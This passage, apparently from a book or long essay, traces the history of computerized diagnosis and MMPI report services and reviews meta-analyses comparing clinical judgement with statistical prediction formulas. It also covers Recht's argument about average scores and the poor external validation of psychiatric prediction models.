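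Legal responsibility was another worry. Yu and colleagues listed the law and cost among the questions their trial left open. If a patient came to harm after a doctor followed a program's advice, a court might blame the doctor, the hospital or the programmers. This problem is worse with an oracle than with a reference tool, because the doctor cannot easily check an oracle's verdict. But liability seems to have been more a fear than a proven cause of failure, and Miller blamed QMR's poor sales on training.

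These programs were expensive to maintain and could become inaccurate without funding. Writing the list of findings for one disease took a contributor two to four weeks of full-time work and drew on 50 to 250 journal articles. By 2010 the project had consumed about 50 person-years. Miller estimates that 1% to 3% of the known findings for a typical disease change each year. With more than 500 diseases and an average of 85 findings each, that means at least 400 corrections a year. Research agencies do not like to pay for this maintenance. MYCIN would have gone out of date faster, because recommended drugs change within a few years, while the signs of an untreated disease change over decades. In one of the ten meningitis cases, MYCIN benefited from a treatment that had so far appeared only in recent specialist journals, an advantage it would have lost once people stopped updating it from those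 journals.

By 2002, according to Miller's slides, the only diagnostic programs in widespread use were small ones that interpret electrocardiograms, blood gases and lung function tests. The measuring equipment already has the data, so nobody needs to type it in, and the interpretation arrives with a result the doctor was going to read anyway. These programs also answer much narrower questions than INTERNIST-I did, so they may owe their success to better accuracy as well as convenience.

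## The 1980s dispute over commercial computer reports

Few doctors used the diagnostic programs of the 1970s and 1980s, but psychologists and psychiatrists bought many computer reports on the MMPI. Fowler's mail-in service had shown there was a market for computer-based test interpretation. By December 1985, Eyde and colleagues knew of 14 commercial systems for the MMPI alone, ten of them new.

Some customers still ordered their reports by mail. Others bought software, typed in the answers and printed the report in their own office. One firm, Psych Systems, sold 30 assessment tools together with the hardware to run them.

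### Secret rules

Customers learned little about how these programs reached their conclusions. Eyde and colleagues found that companies often supplied no user's guide and withheld their rules from both scholars and customers. A few developers disclosed theirs. Lachar had published all the rules and statements of his MMPI program in 1974. Applied Innovations, a newcomer, printed a list of every statement its program could make, with the scores that triggered each one, because it wanted "to totally illuminate the contents of the black box".

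Companies had a commercial reason to keep the rules behind their reports secret. In a chapter of *The Computer and the Decision-Making Process* (Conoley, Gutkin and Wise, 1991), Donald Bersoff and Paul Hofer explain that a competitor could rewrite a published rule in another form, perhaps without infringing copyright, but could not copy one hidden inside a program. Psychologists who bought the reports needed to know the rules because they could be held responsible for the interpretations they passed on. If an interpretation harmed someone, a psychologist who had not known its basis could hardly plead ignorance, because that would mean admitting a breach of professional ethics.

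The University of Minnesota and its licensee, National Computer Systems, sued Applied Innovations over two programs for scoring the MMPI. A federal court ruled in 1987 that copyright protected the test's questions, the lists of questions that made up each scale, and the figures for converting raw scores into T-scores. An appeals court upheld the ruling and damages of more than $387,000 in 1989. Bersoff and Hofer doubted that copyright should cover the conversion figures, which they regarded as discovered facts. The ruling nonetheless stopped one of the few companies that had published its rules from selling its MMPI software.

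### Matarazzo's case

Joseph Matarazzo, a clinical psychologist in Oregon, brought the dispute to a wider public in July 1983 with an editorial in *Science*. He wanted computer interpretations restricted to qualified users until research showed that people without training in testing could use them as validly. He also predicted a "flood of litigation involving unqualified users". Years later, Bersoff and Hofer could find only one reported case that resembled this. It concerned a dating service that had promised computer matching and expert psychological testing but had clerks pair the customers by hand.

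Matarazzo (1986) made the argument at length in *Computerized Clinical Psychological Test Interpretations: Unvalidated Plus All Mean and No Sigma*. The subtitle contains two of his objections. "Unvalidated" meant that nobody had shown the narratives to be accurate, even by primitive scientific standards. "All mean and no sigma" meant that a report described the average person with a given profile (the mean) and left out the spread around that average (sigma), although the clinician had to deal with one particular person.

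Suppose a program prints the same 20 statements about everyone with a certain profile, and each statement is true of 75% of those people. The average report then contains five false statements. These differ from patient to patient, and the report does not identify them. A table like Lachar's for the children's questionnaire would at least have shown the 75% accuracy rate, but most reports gave no such figures.

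Matarazzo gave the example of a man who answered that he stayed at home most of the time. The computer described him as reclusive and withdrawn, but he was in bed with a broken hip. The example closely resembles Meehl's broken-leg case, and here too anyone who had met the man would have corrected the mistake.

He also objected that the reports' fluent, technical prose made them look scientific to buyers who had too little training in testing to judge them. Psychologists sign the reports they write and may have to defend them, but the computer reports were unsigned and had no author who had examined the patient.

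In 1983 the Kansas board that licensed psychologists asked the state's attorney general whether psychologists who signed a computer's report were taking credit for work they had not done, for which they could lose their certification. The attorney general replied that signing was not in itself an offence, but that it would matter whether an average reader would take the report for the psychologist's own work.

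Matarazzo thought the programs had considerable potential and might soon describe a person validly without a clinician's help. Until then, he wanted trained clinicians to use them as tools. He warned that if psychologists did not regulate the practice, legislatures and courts would.

### The defence

The psychologist Bert Green replied first, also in *Science*. He thought Matarazzo had gone too far by seeming to condemn all computerized testing, and he distinguished giving a test by computer from interpreting it by computer. Navy researchers had just moved the armed services' aptitude tests to computers without serious trouble. His correction was fair, but it did not help the companies that sold narrative reports.

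Fowler and James Butcher answered Matarazzo's 1986 article in the same journal under the title "All sigma and no meaning". Yossef Ben-Porath and Butcher defended computer interpretation in a review that year, as did the psychologist Kevin Murphy in 1987. An important argument in its defence was that clinicians' own reports also lacked the validation Matarazzo demanded of programs.

The evidence supports them on this point. Moreland reviewed studies from the 1950s and 1960s and concluded that clinicians' interpretations were so inaccurate that a program could disagree seriously with a clinician and still be quite valid. In a 1974 thesis, L. L. S. Chase asked MMPI experts to write reports on patients and, some weeks later, to rate the same patients directly from their test profiles. The direct ratings correlated .45 with those of psychologists who knew the patients or had studied their histories.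 When other professionals rated the patients from the experts' written reports, the correlation was only .32. Even without a computer, putting the interpretation into prose and having someone else read it halved the variance explained, from 20% to 10%.

Fowler and Butcher both had a personal interest in computer reports. Fowler had written the Roche program, and Butcher had written the Minnesota Report, which National Computer Systems sold. Their argument is a good answer to anyone who wants to replace computer reports with a psychologist's, but a weak answer to Matarazzo's complaint that untrained people were buying computer reports, because the poor record of human reports does not help a buyer spot a bad computer report. A company can also sell the same mistake throughout the country, whereas a careless psychologist misleads only his own clients and their doctors.

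In a 1984 review of personality assessment, Richard Lanyon worried more about the market than the technology. He feared that the many unsatisfactory services would drive out the few good ones, because professionals generally could not tell them apart. "Lack of demonstrated program validity has now become the norm," he wrote. If buyers cannot recognize accuracy, a company that spends years collecting data has higher costs than its rivals but no advantage that customers can see.

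Chase's thesis offers some support for this. Clinicians who knew the patients rated the reports from Roche and Caldwell as good and those from Behaviordyne, another early service, as poor. They praised Caldwell's English and complained about Behaviordyne's. But when Chase compared the reports' content with separate ratings of the patients, Behaviordyne's matched most closely. The study covered only three types of profile, but it suggests that clinicians could prefer a less accurate report because it was better written.

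### How to test a narrative

A narrative report is harder to test than a score, which is a single number that a researcher can correlate with an outcome. The narrative may contain 50 sentences, some of them vague, chosen by rules the researcher has never seen. Moreland describes two ways of testing such a report.

In the first, one person reads the report without meeting the patient and fills in a rating form. Another person, who knows the patient, fills in the same form, and the researcher correlates the two sets of ratings. Moreland did this for the Roche and Lachar programs, using 70 profiles of widely different types chosen from 1,186. The correlations averaged .36.

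That figure measures the readers as well as the reports. Two people who read the same report often drew different conclusions from it, and their ratings generally correlated only in the .50s. They found it hard to turn words like "mild" and "often" into numbers. One reader ignored the narrative altogether and looked only at the list of alarming answers the patient had given. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the readers' agreement. With agreement of .55 this gives

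.36 / √.55 = .49

which estimates how well the reports would have done with perfectly consistent readers. Moreland came to think that the practical problems of this method were insurmountable, partly because no rating form covered more than a small part of what a large program could print.

The other method is to give the report to a clinician who knows the patient and ask whether it is accurate. Moreland calls this a customer satisfaction study. Such studies are easier to run and can show a developer which statements to fix. For example, researchers at the Veterans Administration rewrote every statement that clinicians had called accurate less than 60% of the time, then tested the program again.

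The method also makes it easy to get a favorable result. In a study of his MMPI program with 1,410 patients, Lachar told raters to mark a paragraph accurate if they had no information about it. Some raters had spent only an hour with the patient, after which few clinicians could say whether "Hostility is likely to be expressed in an indirect manner." Despite the large sample, 15 of the 40 main paragraphs received fewer than ten ratings each because the profiles that triggered them were uncommon.

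Neither method shows how a report would have changed if the scores had been slightly different. In one example from Lachar's program, two patients have a high depression score, and their other clinical scales are within the same limits. The first scores 70 on hysteria, and the report describes someone with little insight and little genuine wish for help, whose prognosis is poor. The second scores 69, and the report states that such people often respond well to drugs and psychotherapy. A person's score may vary by far more than one point between two sittings. A human interpreter would probably have hedged, but the program applied its cutoff exactly.

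### The Barnum effect

The Barnum effect is the greatest weakness of asking clinicians whether a report is right. Meehl named it in 1956 after the showman P. T. Barnum, referring to descriptions that fit a patient "largely or wholly by virtue of their triviality". Such descriptions can score well, as a stereotype of the average patient did in Halbower's study.

In 1978 Butcher compared the usual validation study of test reports to the way a rookie policeman might show a witness a single photograph and ask whether this is the man, instead of holding a proper line-up. The equivalent of a line-up is to give each rater two reports on the same patient, one genuine and one bogus, without revealing which is which.

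C. J. Green tried a version of this in 1982. Thirty-two graduate students answered a personality questionnaire as if they were patients of a particular kind. Each then rated two reports, one based on those answers and one that Green had picked at random. The students rated the genuine reports good or excellent more than three times as often as the random ones. But they were acting out textbook cases and had given the answers themselves, so they probably found the genuine report easier to recognize than a clinician with a real patient would.

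Moreland and J. A. Onstad ran a more realistic test in the mid-1980s. Seven psychologists and a psychiatrist rated 86 pairs of Minnesota Reports. One report in each pair came from the patient's own profile and the other from a similar profile that was not the patient's. The raters thought that the second report came from an experimental version of the program. The table gives the percentage of ratings that were "accurate" rather than "inaccurate".

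| Section of the report | Genuine | Bogus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity of the profile | 90% | 79% | 11 points |
| Symptoms | 74% | 43% | 31 points |
| Interpersonal relations | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| Stability of behaviour | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Diagnosis | 82% | 48% | 34 points |
| Treatment | 76% | 53% | 23 points |

Across all six sections, raters judged the genuine reports accurate 82% of the time and the bogus ones 60%. Without the bogus reports, the study would have produced only the 82% figure, even though a report on somebody else could have reached most of it. The sections with the highest scores were not the most informative. Raters accepted 90% of the genuine statements about the stability of the patient's behaviour but also 75% of the bogus ones, while the sections on symptoms and diagnosis were much more useful for distinguishing between patients.

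The 22-point difference is good evidence that the Minnesota Report conveyed something about the individual. It may understate how much, because the bogus profiles resembled the real ones, so some of their statements would have been true of the individual too. Moreland's employer sold the program, but the raters did not know which report was genuine, which strongly protects against bias. Anyone testing the reports that large language models now write also needs raters to compare genuine and bogus reports without knowing which is which.

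### Seven programs at Walter Reed

The Minnesota Report was only one program, and buyers needed to know how competing products compared. Eyde and colleagues, who worked for the US government's personnel office and the Army, invited nine companies to join a comparison. Seven took part, including all four of the older services. The companies were not a random sample of the market, and any company that doubted its product could decline.

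The subjects were 28 servicemen in their twenties. Twenty-six had been patients at Walter Reed Army Medical Center in Washington between 1983 and 1985, and the other two were healthy soldiers from an Army survey. They formed 14 pairs, each with one Black man and one white man who had the same type of MMPI profile. Thirteen Army psychologists agreed to act as raters, but one man's ratings were lost in the mail.

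Each psychologist rated reports on six men. Four of the men were the same for every rater, a pair with high scores on depression and psychasthenia (the 2/7 code) and the healthy pair with no high scores. The other two were a pair with a different profile, and no other psychologist rated their reports. For each man, the psychologist read the case file and then all seven reports, and classified every numbered sentence as accurate, somewhat accurate, inaccurate, impossible to judge from the file, or too general or repetitive to add anything. Each rater classified 1,653 sentences for the four shared cases alone.

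The reports varied widely in length. For the white man with the 2/7 profile, Behaviordyne's report had 225 sentences and the Morris-Tomlinson Report had 21. Another Behaviordyne report had 366. The table ranks the programs by the raters' final judgement of overall accuracy. The percentages are medians and exclude sentences that were too general or impossible to check.

| Program | Median rank | 2/7 profile: accurate | 2/7 profile: inaccurate | Other patients: accurate | Other patients: inaccurate |
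|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota Report | 1 | 49% | 6% | 40% | 8% |
| Caldwell Report | 3 | 46% | 4% | 34% | 12% |
| Lachar's program (WPS) | 3.5 | 33% | 20% | 40% | 13% |
| Psych Systems (FASTTEST) | 4 | 31% | 24% | 24% | 17% |
| Applied Innovations | 5 | 24% | 38% | 22% | 33% |
| Morris-Tomlinson | 6 | 40% | 24% | 33% | 9% |
| Behaviordyne | 7 | 26% | 21% | 22% | 32% |

The remaining sentences were "somewhat accurate". Only about half of the best program's relevant sentences were fully accurate, even though MMPI research had covered this profile well, but few were plainly wrong. Applied Innovations' 2/7 report contained more false statements than accurate ones. Publishing the rules let a careful buyer read them, but evidently did not make them good.

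The programs' reports on the two healthy soldiers were worse in another way, because the raters could not check about half of the sentences. This was partly because the raters had only a questionnaire to go on. Behaviordyne also offered diagnoses for these men, which the raters judged inaccurate in 16 of 24 evaluations and accurate in one. Three of the other programs mostly offered no diagnosis, which was correct.

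The raters agreed fairly well about which programs were better. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, they reached .60 for accuracy and .66 for helpfulness in deciding what to do with a patient. On a single case their agreement was lower. For three of the shared cases, one psychologist's ratings of the seven programs correlated .44 to .49 with another's, and for the healthy Black soldier only .16. Averaging cancels much of this disagreement:

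reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of raters and r is the correlation between two of them. With 12 raters, .49 becomes .92 and .16 becomes .70. The study's averages are therefore fairly trustworthy, but a psychologist who tried out a program on one patient would have had only the first figure to rely on. Lanyon was right to doubt that buyers could sort the market out for themselves.

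Eyde and colleagues found negligible differences in accuracy between the reports on Black men and those on white men. The comparison mattered because the MMPI's norms came from white Minnesotans. If the scales had exaggerated disturbance in Black men, reports on them should have matched their case files less well. But the study had only one pair for each type of profile, and all 12 raters were white, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

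Some features of the design probably affected the ranking. The raters saw each report as the company sold it, with its name, so reputation and prose style could have influenced them. Almost all of them used Lachar's manual in their work, so they might have found his program's statements familiar. The hospital had also interpreted these patients' MMPIs at the time, and the case files may have included some of those interpretations. That would have favoured programs that gave the standard reading of a profile over an unconventional program such as Behaviordyne, and might help explain why it came last here after doing best against Chase's separate ratings.

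Eyde and colleagues did not include a bogus report because they thought the raters already had enough to do. The category for general statements removed some of the Barnum effect, but only when raters noticed that a sentence was trivial. Omitting a bogus report casts more doubt on the percentages than on the ranking. Eyde and colleagues concluded that the best programs had moderate validity, and that quality depended on how well each developer had used the research and clinical lore on the MMPI.

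### The 1986 guidelines

According to *Guidelines for Computer Testing*, the American Psychological Association was getting several calls a week from members with questions or complaints about computerized testing. In January 1984 its directors told two committees to write guidelines, and the association adopted 31 in February 1986. Green, who helped write them, reprints the text in the book edited by Conoley and colleagues.

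The guidelines required users to know the test and the research on it, to use a computer's interpretation only together with their own professional judgement, and to decide for each patient whether it applied. The advice on when to overrule the computer was an attempt to satisfy both Matarazzo and Meehl. A qualified professional made the final decision, but one with no more information than a statistical system was unlikely to improve on its interpretation, and should alter it "only for good and compelling reasons". Green admitted that this came down firmly on both sides. The advice about statistical systems was close to Meehl's in 1957, but most of the programs on sale were not statistical. The guidelines noted that a user who changed a report from one of those programs was substituting his own judgement for another clinician's, which is a much weaker reason to leave the report unchanged.

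Developers had more responsibilities. They were to give users the patient's original scores, explain how the statements followed from them, and separate statements based on research from those based on opinion. They were also to provide enough information about the experts for users to weigh their views. If a report used research to predict an outcome, the developer should show how often that outcome had occurred among people with similar results. This would have provided some of the sigma that Matarazzo said was missing. Developers also had to check that a retest would put most people in the same category, which addresses the problem of the single point on the hysteria scale.

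The companies won the argument over how much of their systems they could keep secret. An early draft would have given scholarly reviewers access to the whole system, but publishers would not accept it. The final version called for "adequate information" and "reasonable access", and did not require companies to disclose their full set of statements or exact cutoffs. Green thought little was lost, because reviewers could seldom work out from the code what a program would do. He suggested that they enter a set of answers, change a few and compare the reports. This is a good way to find abrupt jumps and contradictions, but it cannot show whether a statement is true of the patients whose reports include it.

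The guidelines were advisory. The association's rules bound only individual psychologists, and most sellers were companies, so a firm could ignore the guidelines at little risk. No good count exists of how many complied. Eyde and colleagues were still complaining of missing user's guides and secret rules in 1991, which suggests the guidelines had not changed the trade much in five years.

Researchers responded somewhat better. Moreland credits three studies from the mid-1980s onward, including the one at Walter Reed, with following his 1985 advice on testing narratives. But a result for one version of a program is weak evidence about the next version, or about a rival with different rules. *Computer utilization and clinical judgment in psychological assessment reports* (2006), published twenty years after the guidelines, concluded that clinicians' judgement and computer interpretations each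 had weaknesses. It advised clinicians, who still had to check the reports themselves, to make sure that they used only valid interpretations.

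## Counting the comparisons: the meta-analyses and their limits

Meehl's 1954 review had at most 20 studies to draw on. By the 1990s there were well over a hundred. William Grove, Meehl's colleague at Minnesota, set out with four others to find them all and combine them in a meta-analysis, which puts the results of separate studies on one scale and summarizes them. Grove and Meehl previewed the results in 1996, and Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, in 2000.

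### What went into the count

Grove's group included English-language studies from the 1920s onward if they tested predictions about health or human behaviour and reported the accuracy of at least one human judgement and one mechanical method. The outcomes included diagnoses, parole violations, success in training and the bankruptcy of firms. Some judges had probably not gone beyond high school, while others were medical specialists. Some mechanical methods used only a single cutoff on one test.

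The group left out studies that reported only that the two methods "did not differ significantly", because these gave no accuracies to compare. This probably removed some ties, so ties may be a little more common than the count shows. Grove and Meehl do not list cross-validation among their conditions, so some formulas may have been scored on the same patients they were fitted to.

The search found 136 studies with 617 comparisons, since many studies tried several formulas or several groups of judges. For each study the group took the median difference between the clinical and mechanical predictions, so that a study with 50 formulas counted once. They called a study a win for one side only if the difference was at least 0.1 on their common scale. In the middle of the range, that means a hit rate of 60% against 50%. Near the top, 95% against 90% is enough, because the scale stretches differences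 between very accurate methods. (Recht describes the threshold as about five percentage points, which is right only at that upper end.)

In the preview, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were about level and 8 favoured the clinician. Recht's percentages for the final paper correspond to 63, 65 and 8 studies, so one study seems to have moved from the first group to the second. In the final paper, Grove and colleagues found the formula substantially ahead in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis. The preview's figure is at the top of that range. On average, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate. If that is a relative gain, a formula would be right about 66 times in 100 where a clinician was right 60 times.

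Formulas predict better on the whole, though not by much in a typical study, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Of the 72 studies that found one method better, 64 favoured the formula and 8 favoured the clinician. If the two methods were really equal, the chance of a split that lopsided in the formula's favour would be less than one in a billion.

Grove had hoped to find areas where clinicians excel, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl attributed them to sampling error combined with the extra information clinicians often had. They added that someone who favours clinical judgement could read the same studies as evidence that it works better in a few settings. They preferred their own reading because theory gave them strong reason to expect formulas to do better and because nobody had clearly replicated an exception. Repeating the eight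 studies would be a better way to decide between the two readings.

### Experience, interviews and the kind of formula

Clinicians' experience and years of professional training made little or no difference to how they compared with the formula. Goldberg had found the same with his staff and trainee psychologists.

Clinicians often had more information than the formula, and never less, but this did not make up for their lower accuracy. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to the formula when the data included a clinical interview. The finding compares different studies, so those with interviews may have differed in other ways, such as having harder questions. Interviews could also still provide useful ratings for a formula. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the belief that meeting the patient gives the clinician a decisive advantage.

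Among the mechanical methods, weighted linear equations did best, and simple sums of raw scores did less well. This is consistent with Dawes's finding on equal weights, because he first put the cues on a common scale. If one test runs from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 100, adding the raw scores lets the second test dominate the total.

Formulas in which one variable changes the meaning of another seemed to do better than plain addition, but nearly all of that advantage came from Goldberg's study, which carried great weight in this analysis because he had tried so many formulas. Without it, the hit rates differed by about two percentage points.

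In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a meta-analysis confined to predictions by mental health practitioners. They found 67 studies from 56 years of research, and in their most stringent set of 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners. Recht gives the tally as 52% in favour of the statistical method, 38% about level and 10% in favour of the clinician. The result is close to Grove's but does not independently confirm it, because the two groups must have counted many of the same studies.

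### Doctors against prediction rules

Results in medicine are less one-sided. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, collected 31 studies in which doctors and a statistically derived rule assessed the same patients for conditions such as blood clots, broken ankles and appendicitis. They included only rules tested on a different population from the one used to build them, and only studies with an objective way of determining who had the disease.

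Sanders and colleagues compared the methods on two measures: how many patients each declared free of the disease, which saves tests and treatment, and how many of those patients actually had it. The rule missed a smaller proportion of cases than clinicians did in two of the 46 comparisons, about the same proportion in 36 and a larger proportion in eight. The rule did not both miss less disease and clear more patients in any comparison.

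One of the studies they tabulate, by Kline and colleagues in 2008, shows why it is hard to say whether doctors or rules do better. It covered 8,138 emergency patients who might have had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Of every 1,000 patients, about 69 had one. Doctors using their own judgement cleared 670 of them and missed about 20 clots. A rule called PERC, which clears a patient only if none of its warning signs is present, cleared 240 and missed about three. Following the rule would mean sending 430 more people for tests to find 17 more clots, or about 25 extra tests for each additional clot found. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much worse a missed clot is than an unnecessary scan.

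Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences they found arose because rules and doctors used different thresholds for calling a patient sick. In another study, where the thresholds were nearly the same, the two performed almost identically. Among 7,940 patients with a suspected clot, doctors cleared 68% and a rule called the Wells score cleared 69%. In each case, about 3% of those cleared had a clot.

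The design of the studies also makes the results harder to interpret. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors had recorded their findings on a structured form. Such forms had improved diagnosis on their own in the trials of the Leeds program, so these doctors may already have had part of the benefit that a rule brings. The rule may also have had an advantage, because researchers often applied it afterwards from the records, and it was unclear whether they already knew who had the disease. Sanders and colleagues rated 27 of the 31 studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts.

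The studies of ankle injuries show how much doctors' behaviour can change when they are being tested. In two of the three, doctors were much better than the Ottawa ankle rules at avoiding needless X-rays. But they probably knew that the patient would have an X-ray anyway, or could easily get one, so they risked little by saying "no fracture". In a randomized trial, where the decision determined whether the patient had an X-ray, doctors left to themselves sent 99.6% of patients for one, and doctors using the rules sent 79%.

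Newer reviews reach different conclusions. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, looked at medical prognosis, which is predicting what will happen to a patient rather than diagnosing what is wrong now. They measured discrimination, the ability to rank patients who go on to have the outcome above those who do not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians. The table shows their count beside the two older ones.

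| Review | Compared | Formula ahead | About level | Clinician ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and behaviour, 2000 | 136 studies | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| Mental health, 2006 | 48 results | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| Medical prognosis, 2024 | 124 results | 25% | 47% | 28% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. In the last one, "about level" means that the difference was not statistically significant, which can happen in a small study even when the gap is large. The 124 results also came from only 29 studies, and 39 of the 41 studies in the whole review had a high risk of bias. Still, nothing in that row is as lopsided as Grove's 64 to 8. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (2026) likewise found that existing early warning scores did not clearly outperform staff. It suggests that staff may have been better at spotting patients whose course could still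 be changed by treatment.

Formulas, however, still do better than judgement at predicting crime. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, combined 31 studies covering 45,673 judgements of whether people would offend. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgement did, even after allowing for the risk of bias.

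It is not obvious why doctors should do better against formulas than people who judge offenders do. One possible explanation is that a doctor in an emergency department has just examined the patient, while the rule uses only a few findings from that examination. Another is that the doctor may learn within hours whether there was a clot, whereas a parole decision can take years to prove wrong. Neither explanation has much direct evidence, and Goldberg's judges gained little from feedback. Grove found no area in which clinicians excelled across 136 studies, which is a reason for caution about both explanations.

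### Recht's argument from averages

Recht thinks the repeated success of formulas needs less explanation than psychologists have supposed. He argues that statistical rules are more accurate "almost by definition" when predictions are scored by their average success. He calls this metrical determinism, meaning that once everyone agrees on a measure, it determines which procedure is best.

The derivation starts from a list of people, each with recorded data and an outcome that either happens (1) or does not (0). A method gives each person a forecast p, and a scoring function S compares the forecast with the outcome. The method's overall score is the average of these individual scores.

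A forecast may depend only on the recorded data, so two people with identical data must receive the same forecast. That allows the people to be sorted into groups with identical data. If a group has n of the N people and a share q of them have the outcome, the average becomes

average score = sum over groups of (n/N) × [q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)]

Each group's forecast appears only in its own bracket, so the best forecast for one group does not depend on the others. The only information about the individuals in the bracket is q, their outcome rate, so the best forecast is a function of that rate for any scoring function.

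The Brier score, a common measure for forecasts given as probabilities, makes this concrete. It is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, (p − y)², where y is the outcome, so lower is better. Take a group in which 30% of people have the outcome. A forecast of 0.3 for everyone scores

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21

A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.25. In general the score for a group is

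q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is uncertainty that no forecast from these data can remove. The second is a penalty for differing from the group's rate, and it is zero only when p equals q.

Inconsistent forecasts also worsen the score. Suppose a clinician gives half of this group a forecast of 0.1 and the other half 0.5, for no reason connected with the outcome. The average forecast is right at 0.3, but each forecast is off by 0.2, so the score is again 0.25. Goldberg's judges lost accuracy in much the same way when they rated similar profiles differently.

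### Whether the proof makes the evidence unnecessary

Recht himself states that the proof requires known outcome rates, fixed, machine-readable data, and a short list of possible outcomes. In practice, nobody knows the outcome rates in advance, so a forecaster has to estimate them from earlier cases and assume that the future will resemble the past.

The first condition is hard to meet. Burgess scored each of his 21 parole factors as 0 or 1, which makes about 2.1 million possible combinations, and he had only 3,000 parolees. Almost every combination would have had one man or none. Burgess could not look up a rate for each combination, so he added the factors, as nearly every real formula does in some form. The proof that no method can beat the ideal table does not show that Burgess's sum comes closer to that table than a psychiatrist does. Only a comparison of their predictions could show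 that. Wittman's scale for electroshock patients is an even clearer case, since she set the weights by judgement and it still beat the hospital's psychiatrists.

The proof also doesn't cover clinicians who know more than the formula, as they did in most of Grove's studies. Imagine that the group with the 30% rate has 100 members and that a clinician notices something unrecorded about 20 of them. If 80% of those 20 have the outcome, and 17.5% of the other 80 do, forecasting those two rates gives a Brier score of about 0.15, far better than the table's 0.21. The unrecorded clue plays the same role as the broken leg in Meehl's example. A statistician could match the clinician's score by adding the clue to the table, but only after somebody had noticed it and written it down. Clinicians with additional facts seldom did better than the formula, but this is an empirical finding about clinicians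 that no theorem about averages implies.

The phrase "almost by definition" is therefore too strong. Clinicians won 35 of the 124 comparisons in the 2024 review, which they could not have done if definitions decided the matter. Recht does show that a clinician with the same facts as a good table cannot beat the table by thinking harder about those facts.

His argument also helps explain a result in that review. Colunga-Lozano and colleagues found that doctors and models ranked patients about equally well, but the models did better in the four studies that compared calibration. Calibration means that of the patients given a 30% risk, about 30% have the outcome. A doctor who gives every patient exactly twice the true risk still ranks them perfectly, but incurs the (p − q)² penalty on each one. Statistical models are built to match forecasts to rates, so the proof would lead us to expect them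 to do better on calibration, though four studies are not many.

Recht's other objection is to the use of averages. A person facing a decision cares about their own outcome, not the average one, and a doctor or judge may consider benefits that the score leaves out. This is a good reason to ask what a score counts, but a weaker reason to prefer the clinician's forecast, since the odds matter even to someone who faces a decision only once, like the prisoner with the two revolvers. Recht also warns that relying heavily on rules can erode practitioners' expertise and make them complacent, harms that comparing accuracy on one set of cases will not measure.

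### Cheap ties and old comparisons

About half of Grove's studies were near ties, and how to count them depends on cost. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to credit ties to the formula because it is generally cheaper. That holds when a clerk adds up MMPI scores the hospital already has. It is less clear when a doctor has to examine the patient before the rule can be applied, since the doctor will have formed an opinion by then, and someone also has to build the rule and keep it up to date.

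The age of the evidence is another weakness. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the earlier systematic reviews that had concluded structured assessments of offenders were superior. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or before, and 89% had serious flaws. Many had used a legal or administrative decision in place of a clinician's judgement. The law may require a court to release someone it considers dangerous, so the decision is a poor record of what anyone predicted. None of those reviews had compared tools directly with unstructured judgement. The 2025 meta-analysis did, and it also found the tools superior, which supports the earlier conclusion at least for offending.

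### Rules that wear out or do not travel

A formula that wins a comparison can lose its accuracy later. If the outcome rate in the example rises from 30% to 50% and nobody updates the forecast of 0.3, its score worsens from 0.21 to 0.29, while a forecast of 0.5 for everyone would score 0.25. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, while medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. The problem is real, but the study he cites for the claim about medicine concerned recommendations in clinical guidelines, so it is only indirect evidence about risk formulas.

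Formulas can also fail when used at another hospital, as the Leeds program did in Scotland. One explanation is that the patients differ. *Clinical prediction models cannot be trusted when common modeling approaches are followed* gives another, that many models were badly built and had never been as accurate as they looked. Its example is a model published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* for predicting an inherited mutation in people with bowel cancer, whose developers had data on only 38 patients with the mutation. A hospital can adjust a sound model to its own outcome rates, but adjustment will not fix one that mostly fitted chance patterns in a small sample.

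External validation means testing a finished model on people from another place, period or type of clinic, and psychiatry has done little of it. In *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, Meehan, Lewis and colleagues (2022) reviewed 308 models for the onset, course or treatment of mental disorders and judged 94.5% of them to be at high risk of bias. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten patients with the outcome for every variable the researchers consider. Among the models with enough information to check, about a quarter met this standard, and the median was four patients with the outcome per variable.

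Only 62 of the 308 models, about a fifth, had been tested on an independent sample. Meehan and colleagues could compare discrimination between the original and independent samples for 49 models, and 38 of those did worse on the independent sample. Most of the other 11 had been tested on samples too small to be convincing.

The models that do get tested vary widely in performance. Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues (2024), in *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes*, found 28 studies that had validated models of how patients with mood, anxiety or psychotic disorders would respond to treatment. Pooled discrimination was 0.72, about the same as for the medical models. But the prediction interval, which estimates where a further study's result would probably fall, ran from 0.46 to 0.89. A clinic adopting such a model might find that it ranks patients extremely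 well or slightly worse than chance. The number of predictors did not explain the differences, and only two of the studies raised few concerns about both their methods and their relevance to practice.

There is little sign of improvement since then. Costa, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research*, checked 22 prediction studies published in 2022 and 2023. Four, again about a fifth, used external data, and five reported no test of any kind on people other than those used to build the model.

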